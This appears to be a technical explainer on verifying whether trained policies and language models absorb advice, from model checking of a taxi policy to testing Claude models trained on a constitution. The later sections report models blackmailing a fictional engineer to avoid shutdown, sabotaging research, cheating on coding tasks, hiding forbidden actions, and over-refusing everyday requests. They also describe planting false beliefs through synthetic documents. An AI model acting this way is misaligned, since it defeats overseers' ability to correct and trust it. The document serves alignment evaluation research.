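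Storm can also compute the best result that any policy could achieve, which helps a tester interpret a violation. In Gross's model, a policy can keep the fuel rule and finish both jobs with probability 1, so a taxi that breaks the rule there doesn't need to do so to finish the jobs. Storm can optimize one aim subject to another, as when Volk and colleagues find the longest expected game among policies that win Orchard at least 60% of the time. To measure how much reward the taxi would lose by following the advice, a tester could compute the highest expected reward among policies that keep the rule with probability 0.95 and subtract it from the highest expected reward overall.

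### What the taxi results mean

The taxi networks that Gross checked in November 2026 each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote the weights of three networks for the two-job task. The networks were not trained, so the results show what model checking can find, but not how often training makes a policy absorb advice.

Four of these six networks kept the fuel rule without having been given it, so even a probability of 1 is not evidence that advice caused the behavior until the tester has run the same check on unadvised taxis. Gross also had the language models write six networks with the fuel rule in the formula, and all six ended up satisfying it. But if the rule had made no difference, both failures among the 12 networks would still fall in the group without it about 23% of the time. The networks written for the rule could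 also be repaired using the model checker's results, and only five of them satisfied the rule as first written. Model checking removes the sampling error for each network, but six networks per group is still a small sample of what a language model might write. Six training runs per group would likewise be a small sample of the policies that training might produce.

For conformance, a probability of 1 is the strongest result a tester can get, as long as the model of the environment is right. The tester needs a result for whole runs because a network can choose well in most states and still break the rule. Before an edit meant to improve its choices, the network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but kept the rule with probability 1. After the edit, it chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but kept the rule with probability 0. Gross then gave the language model the computed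 probability, a sample of the network's actions and one simulated run. The language model edited the weights again, and the next check gave a probability of 1.

To test generality, Gross changed the number of jobs in the model from two to three and checked the six original networks without altering them. Four completed the third job with probability 1. The other two, one from each language model, completed it with probability 0. Gross checked only whether the taxi finished the third job, so it is unclear whether the four successful networks kept the fuel rule while doing it. To find out, an owner would need to check the formula ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U (jobs_done = 3).

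### Changing what a trained policy sees

COOL-MC also works on trained policies. In the case study *COOL-MC*, named after the tool, Gross (2026) trained a network to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9, and the budget refills every four years. COOL-MC calculated a 3.5% probability that at least one bridge will fail under the trained policy, compared with zero under the best possible policy.

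Gross then gave the network a false date in every state of the chain, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years. The bridges still aged normally. The probability of a failure rose to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance towards the end, when later failures no longer reduce its reward.

Model checking can test the same thing as a minimal pair, but for every reachable state at once. For the fuel rule, a tester could fix the gauge at 10 units, let the real fuel run down, and recompute the probability that the taxi keeps the rule. If the probability doesn't change, the taxi is keeping the rule without using its gauge, perhaps because its route happens to pass the pump. Gross and colleagues made a similar change to their trained taxis in 2022, when they showed the network a fuel level of 6 for every real level from 6 to 10.

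An input can strongly influence a network's output and still have little effect on the property being checked. In the bridge study, the network's output was more sensitive to the condition of the first bridge than to that of the other two. Yet when Gross replaced the first bridge's exact condition with one of three rough grades, the probability of failure only changed from 3.547% to 3.542%. So if a network's output is sensitive to the fuel gauge, the tester still has to check whether this affects how often the taxi follows the rule.

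COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the policy takes there. This helps with checking advice about actions, because the user can then write a formula for the probability that the taxi ever picks up a passenger when it has too little fuel for the ride.

### Language models as policies

The same procedure works when the policy is a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turned each state into a prompt, sent it to the model, and converted the reply into an action. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always got the same reply. The policy is therefore

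π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I writes the prompt, f is the language model and O reads the action from its reply. All three are part of what the check covers, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy, and the tester has to check it again.

They tried five small open models on three tasks. The taxi had to avoid running out of fuel, an agent on slippery ice had to avoid falling into the water, and a trader had to avoid bankruptcy. The table gives the probability of each failure.

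| Policy | Runs out of fuel | Falls into water | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Some of the zeros come from very small chains, which may mean that the policy hardly did anything. On the ice, Mistral's chain had only four states. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so the agent can never have reached it. The sizes match an agent that keeps trying to go up from the top row and slides back and forth along the edge forever. The two models that never ran out of fuel had chains of 6 and 11 states, compared with 252 for the trained taxi. Their prompt didn't mention passengers, and two of DeepSeek's replies contained no valid action. A tester should therefore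 check the size of the chain as well as the probability.

These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model would do. The method would still apply to larger models, though, and it is well suited to testing advice. A tester could build one chain with the fuel rule in the prompt and another without it, then compare the probabilities. For a model trained on the rule, the tester would leave the rule out of the prompt and compare the trained model with the original.

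### Checking what a language model writes

For advice about writing, such as the emoji rule, the states can be pieces of text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a short text and branches on the tokens that the model might add next. A model has many thousands of tokens to choose from, so the method keeps only the most likely ones. It takes tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has k of them, and puts the remaining probability into a single end state. The branching stops after a few tokens, and Storm then computes the probability that the text has some property, such as matching a copyrighted sentence.

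With α at 0.9 and k at 5, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of continuing the opening words of *Lolita* with a close match to the original over five tokens, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B. In another test, the models continued the phrase "The player won because". The probability that Mistral-7B used a male term within five tokens was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for a female term. Each of these two calculations covered only five tokens of text but involved more than 250,000 states and took about 13 hours.

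Such results show less when the end states hold only a small share of the total probability. In the Mistral test, α was 0.8. If the method keeps 80% of the probability at each step, the continuations it has followed after five tokens hold only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability. The computed 3.65% is then a lower bound, and the true figure could be much higher. For an email of 100 tokens, even keeping 99% at each step would cover only about 37% of the probability.

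The gap is a particular problem for the emoji rule. A model that has partly absorbed the rule will give emojis a low probability, so the method will tend to drop the tokens that the tester is looking for. A computed probability of zero would then mean only that emojis weren't among the most likely tokens. The tester should always report how much probability reached the end states, and could also make the method keep every emoji token, however unlikely.

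### Extracting a decision tree

A person can't read a network's weights as rules, but can often follow a decision tree like Bewley and Lecue's, with actions instead of rewards at its leaves. VIPER, the algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a tree to imitate a network, so that a tester can verify the tree. *MAVIPER* (2022) gives a summary of how it works:

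1. Run the current policy, which is the network at first and the latest tree after that, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds, and train a new tree on a weighted sample of them.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to states the network would never visit, and the tree needs examples of what to do there.

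The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the network from s. If the network takes the action it rates highest, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, and it has the same drawback for advice. In the earlier example, the edge of the cliff would count 95 times as much in training the tree as the choice between refuelling and picking up. A tree of limited size may copy the network at the cliff but get the refuelling choice wrong. A tester could give trigger cases extra weight, and either way should measure how often the tree and the network agree on them.

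If the tree matches the network in 99% of decisions and a run has 30 decisions, about 26% of runs will contain at least one mismatch, assuming mismatches are independent. Proving that the tree follows the fuel rule therefore doesn't prove that the network does. The owner can avoid this problem by letting the tree drive the taxi, but the return may be lower.

The tree may also be no easier to read than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for people to follow, and that VIPER works only with discrete actions, which rules out many robots. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the trees are also not the best available for their size.

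Choosing the right questions can make a tree much smaller. When Volk and colleagues turned an optimal policy for Orchard into a tree, it had 15 layers. They then allowed questions about which fruit had the most pieces left, and searched for any good policy that fitted into a small tree. Within a minute they found one that simply picked whichever fruit had the most left. For the taxi, a question about the fuel left over after the ride might also shrink the tree. But a tree found this way describes a new policy, so the owner can't use it to check the taxi that received the advice.

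### Proving bounds on the network itself

Network verifiers need no model of the environment. The tester specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The software then proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input for which it fails, or runs out of time. For example, if a passenger is waiting for a ride that takes 4 units of fuel, the tester could check that the taxi's network never gives "pick up" the highest score when the tank holds between 4 and 7 units. Since the taxi's inputs are whole numbers, a tester could also try them all, but that isn't possible for a robot whose inputs include speeds and distances.

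The difficulty is in getting tight bounds. Gross's networks use the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers,

relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

equals 1 if the fuel is at least 4, and 0 if it is lower, which is how a language model can write a threshold into a network's weights. Now suppose that a verifier has to bound this difference for fuel levels from 4 to 10. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. It finds that relu(fuel − 3) is between 1 and 7 and relu(fuel − 4) is between 0 and 6, so the difference could be anything from −5 to 7. The true value is always 1. The bounds are loose because the method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same fuel level.

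Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by treating each neuron as an expression in the fuel level. Above 4 units, the difference is (fuel − 3) − (fuel − 4), which is exactly 1. If the range starts at 0, the neurons are off for some fuel levels and on for others, so the verifier splits the range into cases and bounds each one. Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so verifying a large network can take a very long time.

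*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with this kind of splitting. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. A property proved by a tiny margin may therefore fail on the computer that drives the taxi. In 2026 the competition stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the specified set as counterexamples. If an output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result couldn't overturn another tool's proof. A tester can reduce the problem by requiring a margin, for instance that the output for refuelling be at least 0.01 higher than the output for picking up.

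A proof of this kind covers one decision. It doesn't show whether the taxi ever reaches those fuel levels with a passenger waiting, or whether it arrives at the pump after turning towards it. To cover whole runs, the tester has to combine the network with a model of how the world responds. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that compute a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. These sets are approximate, and the errors grow with each step. Researchers have mostly demonstrated the methods on small simulated robots.

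Another option is to find a quantity that guarantees safety as long as it never becomes negative. For the taxi, it could be

fuel − distance to the pump − 4.

If this quantity is at least 0 when a passenger boards, and none of the policy's actions makes it negative while the passenger is aboard, the taxi can never carry anyone with fewer than 4 units of fuel. The tester only has to check single steps, however long the run is. But this condition is stricter than the advice. A taxi that drops someone off far from the pump with exactly 4 units left has followed the advice but fails the test, so a failure is not evidence of a violation. Developers often train a second network to find such a quantity, and then have to verify that network too.

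### How large a problem the tools can handle

For tools like COOL-MC, the main limit is the number of states and transitions. These are some published results:

| Problem | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with two jobs | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 seconds |
| Avoiding obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
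| Avoiding obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Failed |

The two obstacle problems come from Gross and colleagues' 2022 paper and were run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, so a larger machine would do better. But each new feature multiplies the number of possible states, which soon exceeds what better hardware can handle. Holding the policy fixed helped much less on these grids than for the taxi, since almost every state remained reachable.

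Model checking is harder with several agents. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) reports that a full battle between two trained Pokémon players was too large to check in 24 hours. A shortened endgame took under seven minutes to check with the policies fixed, but checking ran out of memory at 31.5 million states when every choice was left open.

When the policy is a language model, generating its replies takes most of the time. Llama 3.2 needed 678 seconds for the 691 states of the trading task, or about a second each. At that rate, a chain with a million states would take more than 11 days, although a tester could run many queries in parallel.

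Formal checks mostly cannot be applied to robot policies that work from camera images, such as π0.5. Nobody can list every possible state of a kitchen, and Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to reduce a robot's surroundings to a finite model. Many network verifiers also assume fairly small networks of a simple type, while the newest robot policies use transformers and image-generation methods that the verifiers are only beginning to handle.

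For these policies, a tester can use weaker methods. Falsification searches for a run that breaks the rule, so it can prove that a policy violates the rule but can't prove that it never does. A run-time monitor checks the rule while the robot is working and can stop the robot. A monitor that stops the taxi from picking up passengers when its tank is low would protect them, but it wouldn't show that the taxi had absorbed the advice. It could also hide the taxi's failure to absorb the advice, unless the tester counts how often the monitor intervenes.

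### Correct calculations with misleading results

The model of the environment may be wrong, and small errors in it can change the result a lot. In Orchard, each face of the die has a probability of 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let these probabilities vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. A tester can use such ranges to check whether a conclusion holds despite such errors. In the small taxi chain, if the probability of moving on safely is between 0.85 and 0.95 instead of exactly 0.9, the result lies between about 0.82 and 0.94, so the taxi fails the 0.95 requirement across the whole range.

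In the bridge study, Gross took some of the decay rates from earlier research and made up the rest, and warns readers not to rely on the 3.5%. COOL-MC also lets a developer train a policy in one simulator and check it in a separately written model, but it doesn't test whether the two agree. A simple precaution is to run the policy in both from the same starting states and compare the results.

Even an accurate model can go out of date. Gross's players always face the same game, but a working taxi may find a road closed. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that checking a policy once after training is not enough. In one example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that agents keep measuring how far their model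 departs from the real environment, and treat such routes as unverified until they have enough data. This is a research agenda, and no complete system exists yet.

Model checking covers only the states that the policy reaches in the model, so the two-job check missed the failures on the third job. In the bridge model, the first step draws each bridge's starting condition at random, so a single check covers 27 combinations. A taxi model could cover more states in the same way, by drawing the fuel level, the position of the pump and the number of finished jobs at random. If the owner then requires a probability of 1, the taxi has to keep the rule from every one of these starts, because a single start that led to a violation would lower the probability.

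COOL-MC also assumes that the policy's actions depend only on the current state. A language model that uses earlier parts of the conversation, or a taxi policy that uses its last few stops, violates this assumption. The tester can add this history to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. Including the last three readings of a ten-level gauge could multiply the number of states by 1,000. If the policy can't observe everything that matters, such as the true fuel level behind a faulty gauge, it also becomes harder to compute what the best possible policy could achieve. Volk and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this in every case, though Storm can often give upper and lower bounds.

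Policies that act at random also need care, because simplifying them can hide violations. For the Pokémon players, Gross replaced each random choice with the most likely action. Suppose a taxi that should refuel does so with probability 0.9 and picks up the passenger instead with probability 0.1. The simplified taxi always refuels, so it satisfies the rule with probability 1, but the real taxi has only about a 35% chance of making ten such choices without a violation. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid this by keeping the probabilities of all the actions in the chain, but their method still can't handle policies with memory.

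COOL-MC may also change the policy slightly without the owner noticing. If the policy chooses an unavailable action, such as dropping off a passenger when the taxi is empty, the tool substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result then applies to the real taxi only if its software makes the same substitution.

Finally, the formula may not express what the adviser meant, or a parked taxi may satisfy it. Storm can catch some of these mistakes by computing the lowest and highest probabilities of satisfying the formula that any policy could achieve. If the lowest is 1, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, so it doesn't require anything. If the highest is 0, either the advice is impossible to follow or the translation is wrong, and the adviser should review it before anyone concludes that the policy is at fault.

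## Checking a language model trained on written principles

The fuel rule can be written as one formula, and a program can check which states break it. Guidance for large language models is usually longer and vaguer. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long document about how Claude should think, behave and choose between competing goals. It is not obvious when a principle such as being transparent applies, and sensible people may disagree about whether a particular reply follows it.

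Nobody can list every situation where a written principle applies, so a tester has to sample them, and the sample tends to reflect the failures the tester already had in mind. Reading thousands of long replies takes too much time, so another language model usually grades them, and it makes mistakes too. The model being tested may also detect that it is being tested, a problem that did not arise in the taxi example.

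### Refusals with and without reasons

In tests, language models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then tried to correct this fault. Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

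The researchers began by training on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and Sonnet 4 trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down the chance to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

The researchers then produced the transcripts by a form of context distillation, adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation. The best instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still refused to misbehave, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. In one transcript, it could have altered the performance data behind an unfair comparison, but it explained that this would falsify records and planned to object openly instead. Training on such answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

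Both sets of transcripts showed the same decision, so the improvement must have come from something else in the answers. Dataset size doesn't explain it, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. The reasons given in the answers are probably the explanation, though answers that give reasons may also be longer or better written.

### Training on advice to users

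A low score on a test is weak evidence that training generalises if the model was trained on near-copies of that test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. It has no tools and no chance to misbehave for its own benefit.

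| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

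Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. It also did better on a held-out audit, a test that developers keep separate from training. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like scenarios.

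Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the held-out audit matters. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Training on the test also removed one way to detect the remaining misbehavior.

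Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the process that produced the advice. Normally, Claude drafted a user's question and rewrote it to be more realistic. It then answered with part of the constitution in its prompt, and a new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. When the questions weren't rewritten, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full process. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when the answers weren't rewritten, with a misbehaviour rate of 19%.

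This suggests that just discussing ethical dilemmas isn't enough, and that the content of the answers matters a lot. It's weaker evidence that the constitution made the difference, since a second draft may be better for other reasons. A tester could separate these explanations by having Claude rewrite the answers with only a general request to improve them, or with a different set of principles.

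### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from gaps in safety training. For the Claude 4 models, that training consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the honeypots the model acted through tools such as email. They suggest that in situations safety training didn't cover, a model relies on what it learned about AI systems from ordinary text, including science fiction. In a honeypot about cancer research, Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the scenario gave the assistant a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

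They therefore tried synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble web pages rather than conversations. The texts included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories about AI systems that behaved well. They then briefly trained the model on general chat so that it could hold a conversation. With a large, carefully constructed set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

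The 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 22%, because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much less training. A rate of 19% is still high. But the stories weren't about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention scenarios like the honeypots, so the drop is good evidence of generalisation. Blackmail continued to fall as the number of tokens in the documents increased to about 350 million.

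Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. Many of the stories showed an AI staying calm in difficult conversations or setting healthy boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would have worked.

### Reciting the principles and acting on them

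A model trained on documents about a constitution might learn to recite it without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues tested factual recall of the constitution separately from answers to open-ended questions about values. Among models trained on different sets of documents, those with better recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution.

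The correlation is encouraging, but the models also trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour independently. A better test would compare principles within a single model. If the model follows the principles it recalls well and neglects those it recalls badly, it is harder to attribute the connection to the amount of training. Randomising which principles the documents cover, as with the list of 40 rules, would be a further check.

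Recall and behaviour can also change separately. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving open-ended scores, and they can't explain why. The opposite happened in Agarwal's recipe experiment, where models avoided forbidden ingredients but couldn't list them. A tester therefore needs both measurements for each principle:

| | Acts on the principle in new situations | Doesn't act on it |
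|---|---|---|
| Can state the principle | May have absorbed it, if a comparison model behaves differently | Has memorised the text |
| Can't state the principle | Learned the behaviour from examples, or already had it | Training probably had little effect |

Kutasov and colleagues converted their documents into chats in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant replied with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions. A developer who compared the formats by recall alone would overestimate how much the format affects behaviour.

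After training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained after further training on good answers about values, and Kutasov and colleagues found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe how Claude should think without answering that way itself, so a tester should use both wordings.

### Holding a belief under pressure

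Stricter tests exist for facts than for principles. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 24 false facts, one at a time, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared putting the fact in the prompt, editing particular weights, and training on 40,000 generated documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

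The generality tests used tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Editing the weights worked badly, but models with the fact in the prompt and models trained on documents both used it in these tasks, except when the fact was among the most absurd.

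The researchers then put the models under pressure. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. Models with the fact in the prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Prompting had done about as well as training on documents in the practical tasks, so those tasks alone would not have shown this difference.

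*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later combined the two methods by training a model on documents that agreed with whatever facts its prompt contained, so that it would learn to accept new facts placed there. The paper reports that this worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned those facts more readily in long arguments than models trained on one fact each. So if a model behaves well with its principles in the prompt, a tester should also argue with it over several turns, and then try it without the prompt.

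The result can also depend on the task. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Internal measurements were also inconclusive, since standard probes classified facts from the prompt as true even though the models abandoned many of them under pressure.

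Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and noted that moral beliefs may behave differently. A model can learn from a document that Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, accept this as true, and still lie. Testers also need to try both good and bad arguments, because a model shouldn't resist every argument. It should keep refusing to blackmail someone however clever the argument, but it should change its advice about the power grid if the user supplies important new information.

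### Changing the principles or the reward

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the written principles to test whether they affect a model's values. They trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave. This training came between general pre-training and the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with different specs and identical later training could end up with different values. Only the documents differed, so this is good evidence that their content matters.

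*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used written descriptions of good behaviour to produce a reward. The researchers defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and awareness of risk. A language model wrote difficult conversations about these traits in 12 domains, along with criteria for a good reply to each. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

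The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on coding tasks and health advice, and many came from other researchers.

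Training on these conversations could have produced the gains regardless of which behaviour was rewarded. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. This is a strong control because only the standard for a good reply changed.

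They also tested whether good behaviour in one domain carries over to others. One model's special training data contained only conversations about health. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its scores across all 19 were 11.3 points higher on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A different model, trained on the traits without any conversations about health or science, improved on health evaluations. Coding and health still overlap here, because both reward honesty about what the model can't do. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this, and think such shared traits may be why training generalises.

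A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing more often. In the alignment evaluations, the model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests and the comparison model refused 13.2%. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Refusals therefore don't explain most of the gains, but the extra refusals of everyday requests are a minor example of applying principles too broadly.

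### Behaviour after further training

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it principles. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The benefits of the documents lasted throughout. But this training rewarded much the same behaviour as the constitution describes, so it was an easy test. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

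Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried the opposite, training two models to give bad medical advice. Both got worse at medicine. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model trained on the traits fell by 0.08, while the other model's fell by 0.36. However, the other model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general. The comparison model trained on the standard mixture would have been a better control.

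The researchers used that better control in another experiment, in which they added text to the prompt describing a character who gave bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Text describing a careful medical adviser improved both models by almost the same amount, so the trained model hadn't just become less responsive to its prompt. Testing with both characters is a good way to distinguish a model that holds to its principles from one that resists all instructions.

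### How often alignment training generalises

Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Kutasov and colleagues and of Jagadeesh and colleagues.

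Kutasov and colleagues found that training on refusals in test-like scenarios generalised poorly, whereas training on advice to users and documents about principles generalised well. They had tried many datasets before settling on the best ones, so their successes don't show how often a new attempt will work. The experiments mostly used models from 2025, and the researchers don't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones.

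Automated research gives some further support to the optimistic side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents repeatedly adjusted their methods to improve scores on public benchmarks, which could easily have produced narrow fixes, but the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and a long constitution covers many faults that they don't yet know how to measure.

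Experience with released models supports Lindsey's caution. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the honeypots. But Lindsey describes incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The honeypots didn't cover such attacks, so a model could score zero on them and still carry one out.

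It seems that alignment training can generalise widely but often doesn't, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. A developer should therefore assume that a new training method has changed behaviour only in familiar situations until held-out tests show otherwise. One such test isn't enough. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations among OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, so a model's good result on one evaluation is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

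### A test plan for one principle

Suppose a developer wants to check whether a model has absorbed the principle that it should never bypass a required human approval. The results so far suggest this procedure:

1. Write the test scenarios before generating any training data, and keep them away from the people and models that produce it. Search the training data for close matches, and remove them.
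2. Train a comparison model on the same amount of text about a different principle, with the same later training.
3. Ask both models what the principle requires, in terms of "you" and of "Claude". Keep these scores separate from the behavioural results.
4. Run the scenarios as ordinary chats and as tasks with tools, with several names for the assistant. Include near-scope cases, such as an action that needs no approval, to catch a model that asks permission for everything.
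5. Give an auditor, whether a person or another model, time to look for violations without a fixed list of scenarios.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after each later stage of training, adding some new scenarios every time.

Models should be tested separately with tools present, even when the tools seem irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chats used for safety training. The tools were never useful for the user's request, yet performance on the honeypots improved faster. If a format change this small affects what a model learns, a test in a single format could easily miss a failure.

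As with the taxi's repeated episodes, running the same scenarios more times doesn't make up for having few of them. Twenty scenarios, each run ten times for every combination of two formats and three names, produce 1,200 transcripts. Even if none contains a violation, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations in which the model would reliably break the principle is about 14%. Adding 280 scenarios, also without violations, would lower it to about 1%. Both figures assume that the scenarios are a random sample of situations where the principle applies. In practice they aren't, so the open-ended audit is also needed.

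### Errors made by model graders

Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training transcripts with a preference model, which scores replies and supplies the reward in ordinary training. This worked even worse than using a language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. They think the preference model was a poor measure of good behaviour in these scenarios. A developer who used the same preference model to select the training data and grade the results might not notice the problem.

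Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low rate. Let p be the true rate of violations, s the share of violations that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The reported rate q is then

q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Suppose a grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. A reported violation rate of 22% then corresponds to a true rate of about 22.7%, and 15% to 14.8%. But a reported rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of only 1.1%, because most of the flagged replies are false alarms.

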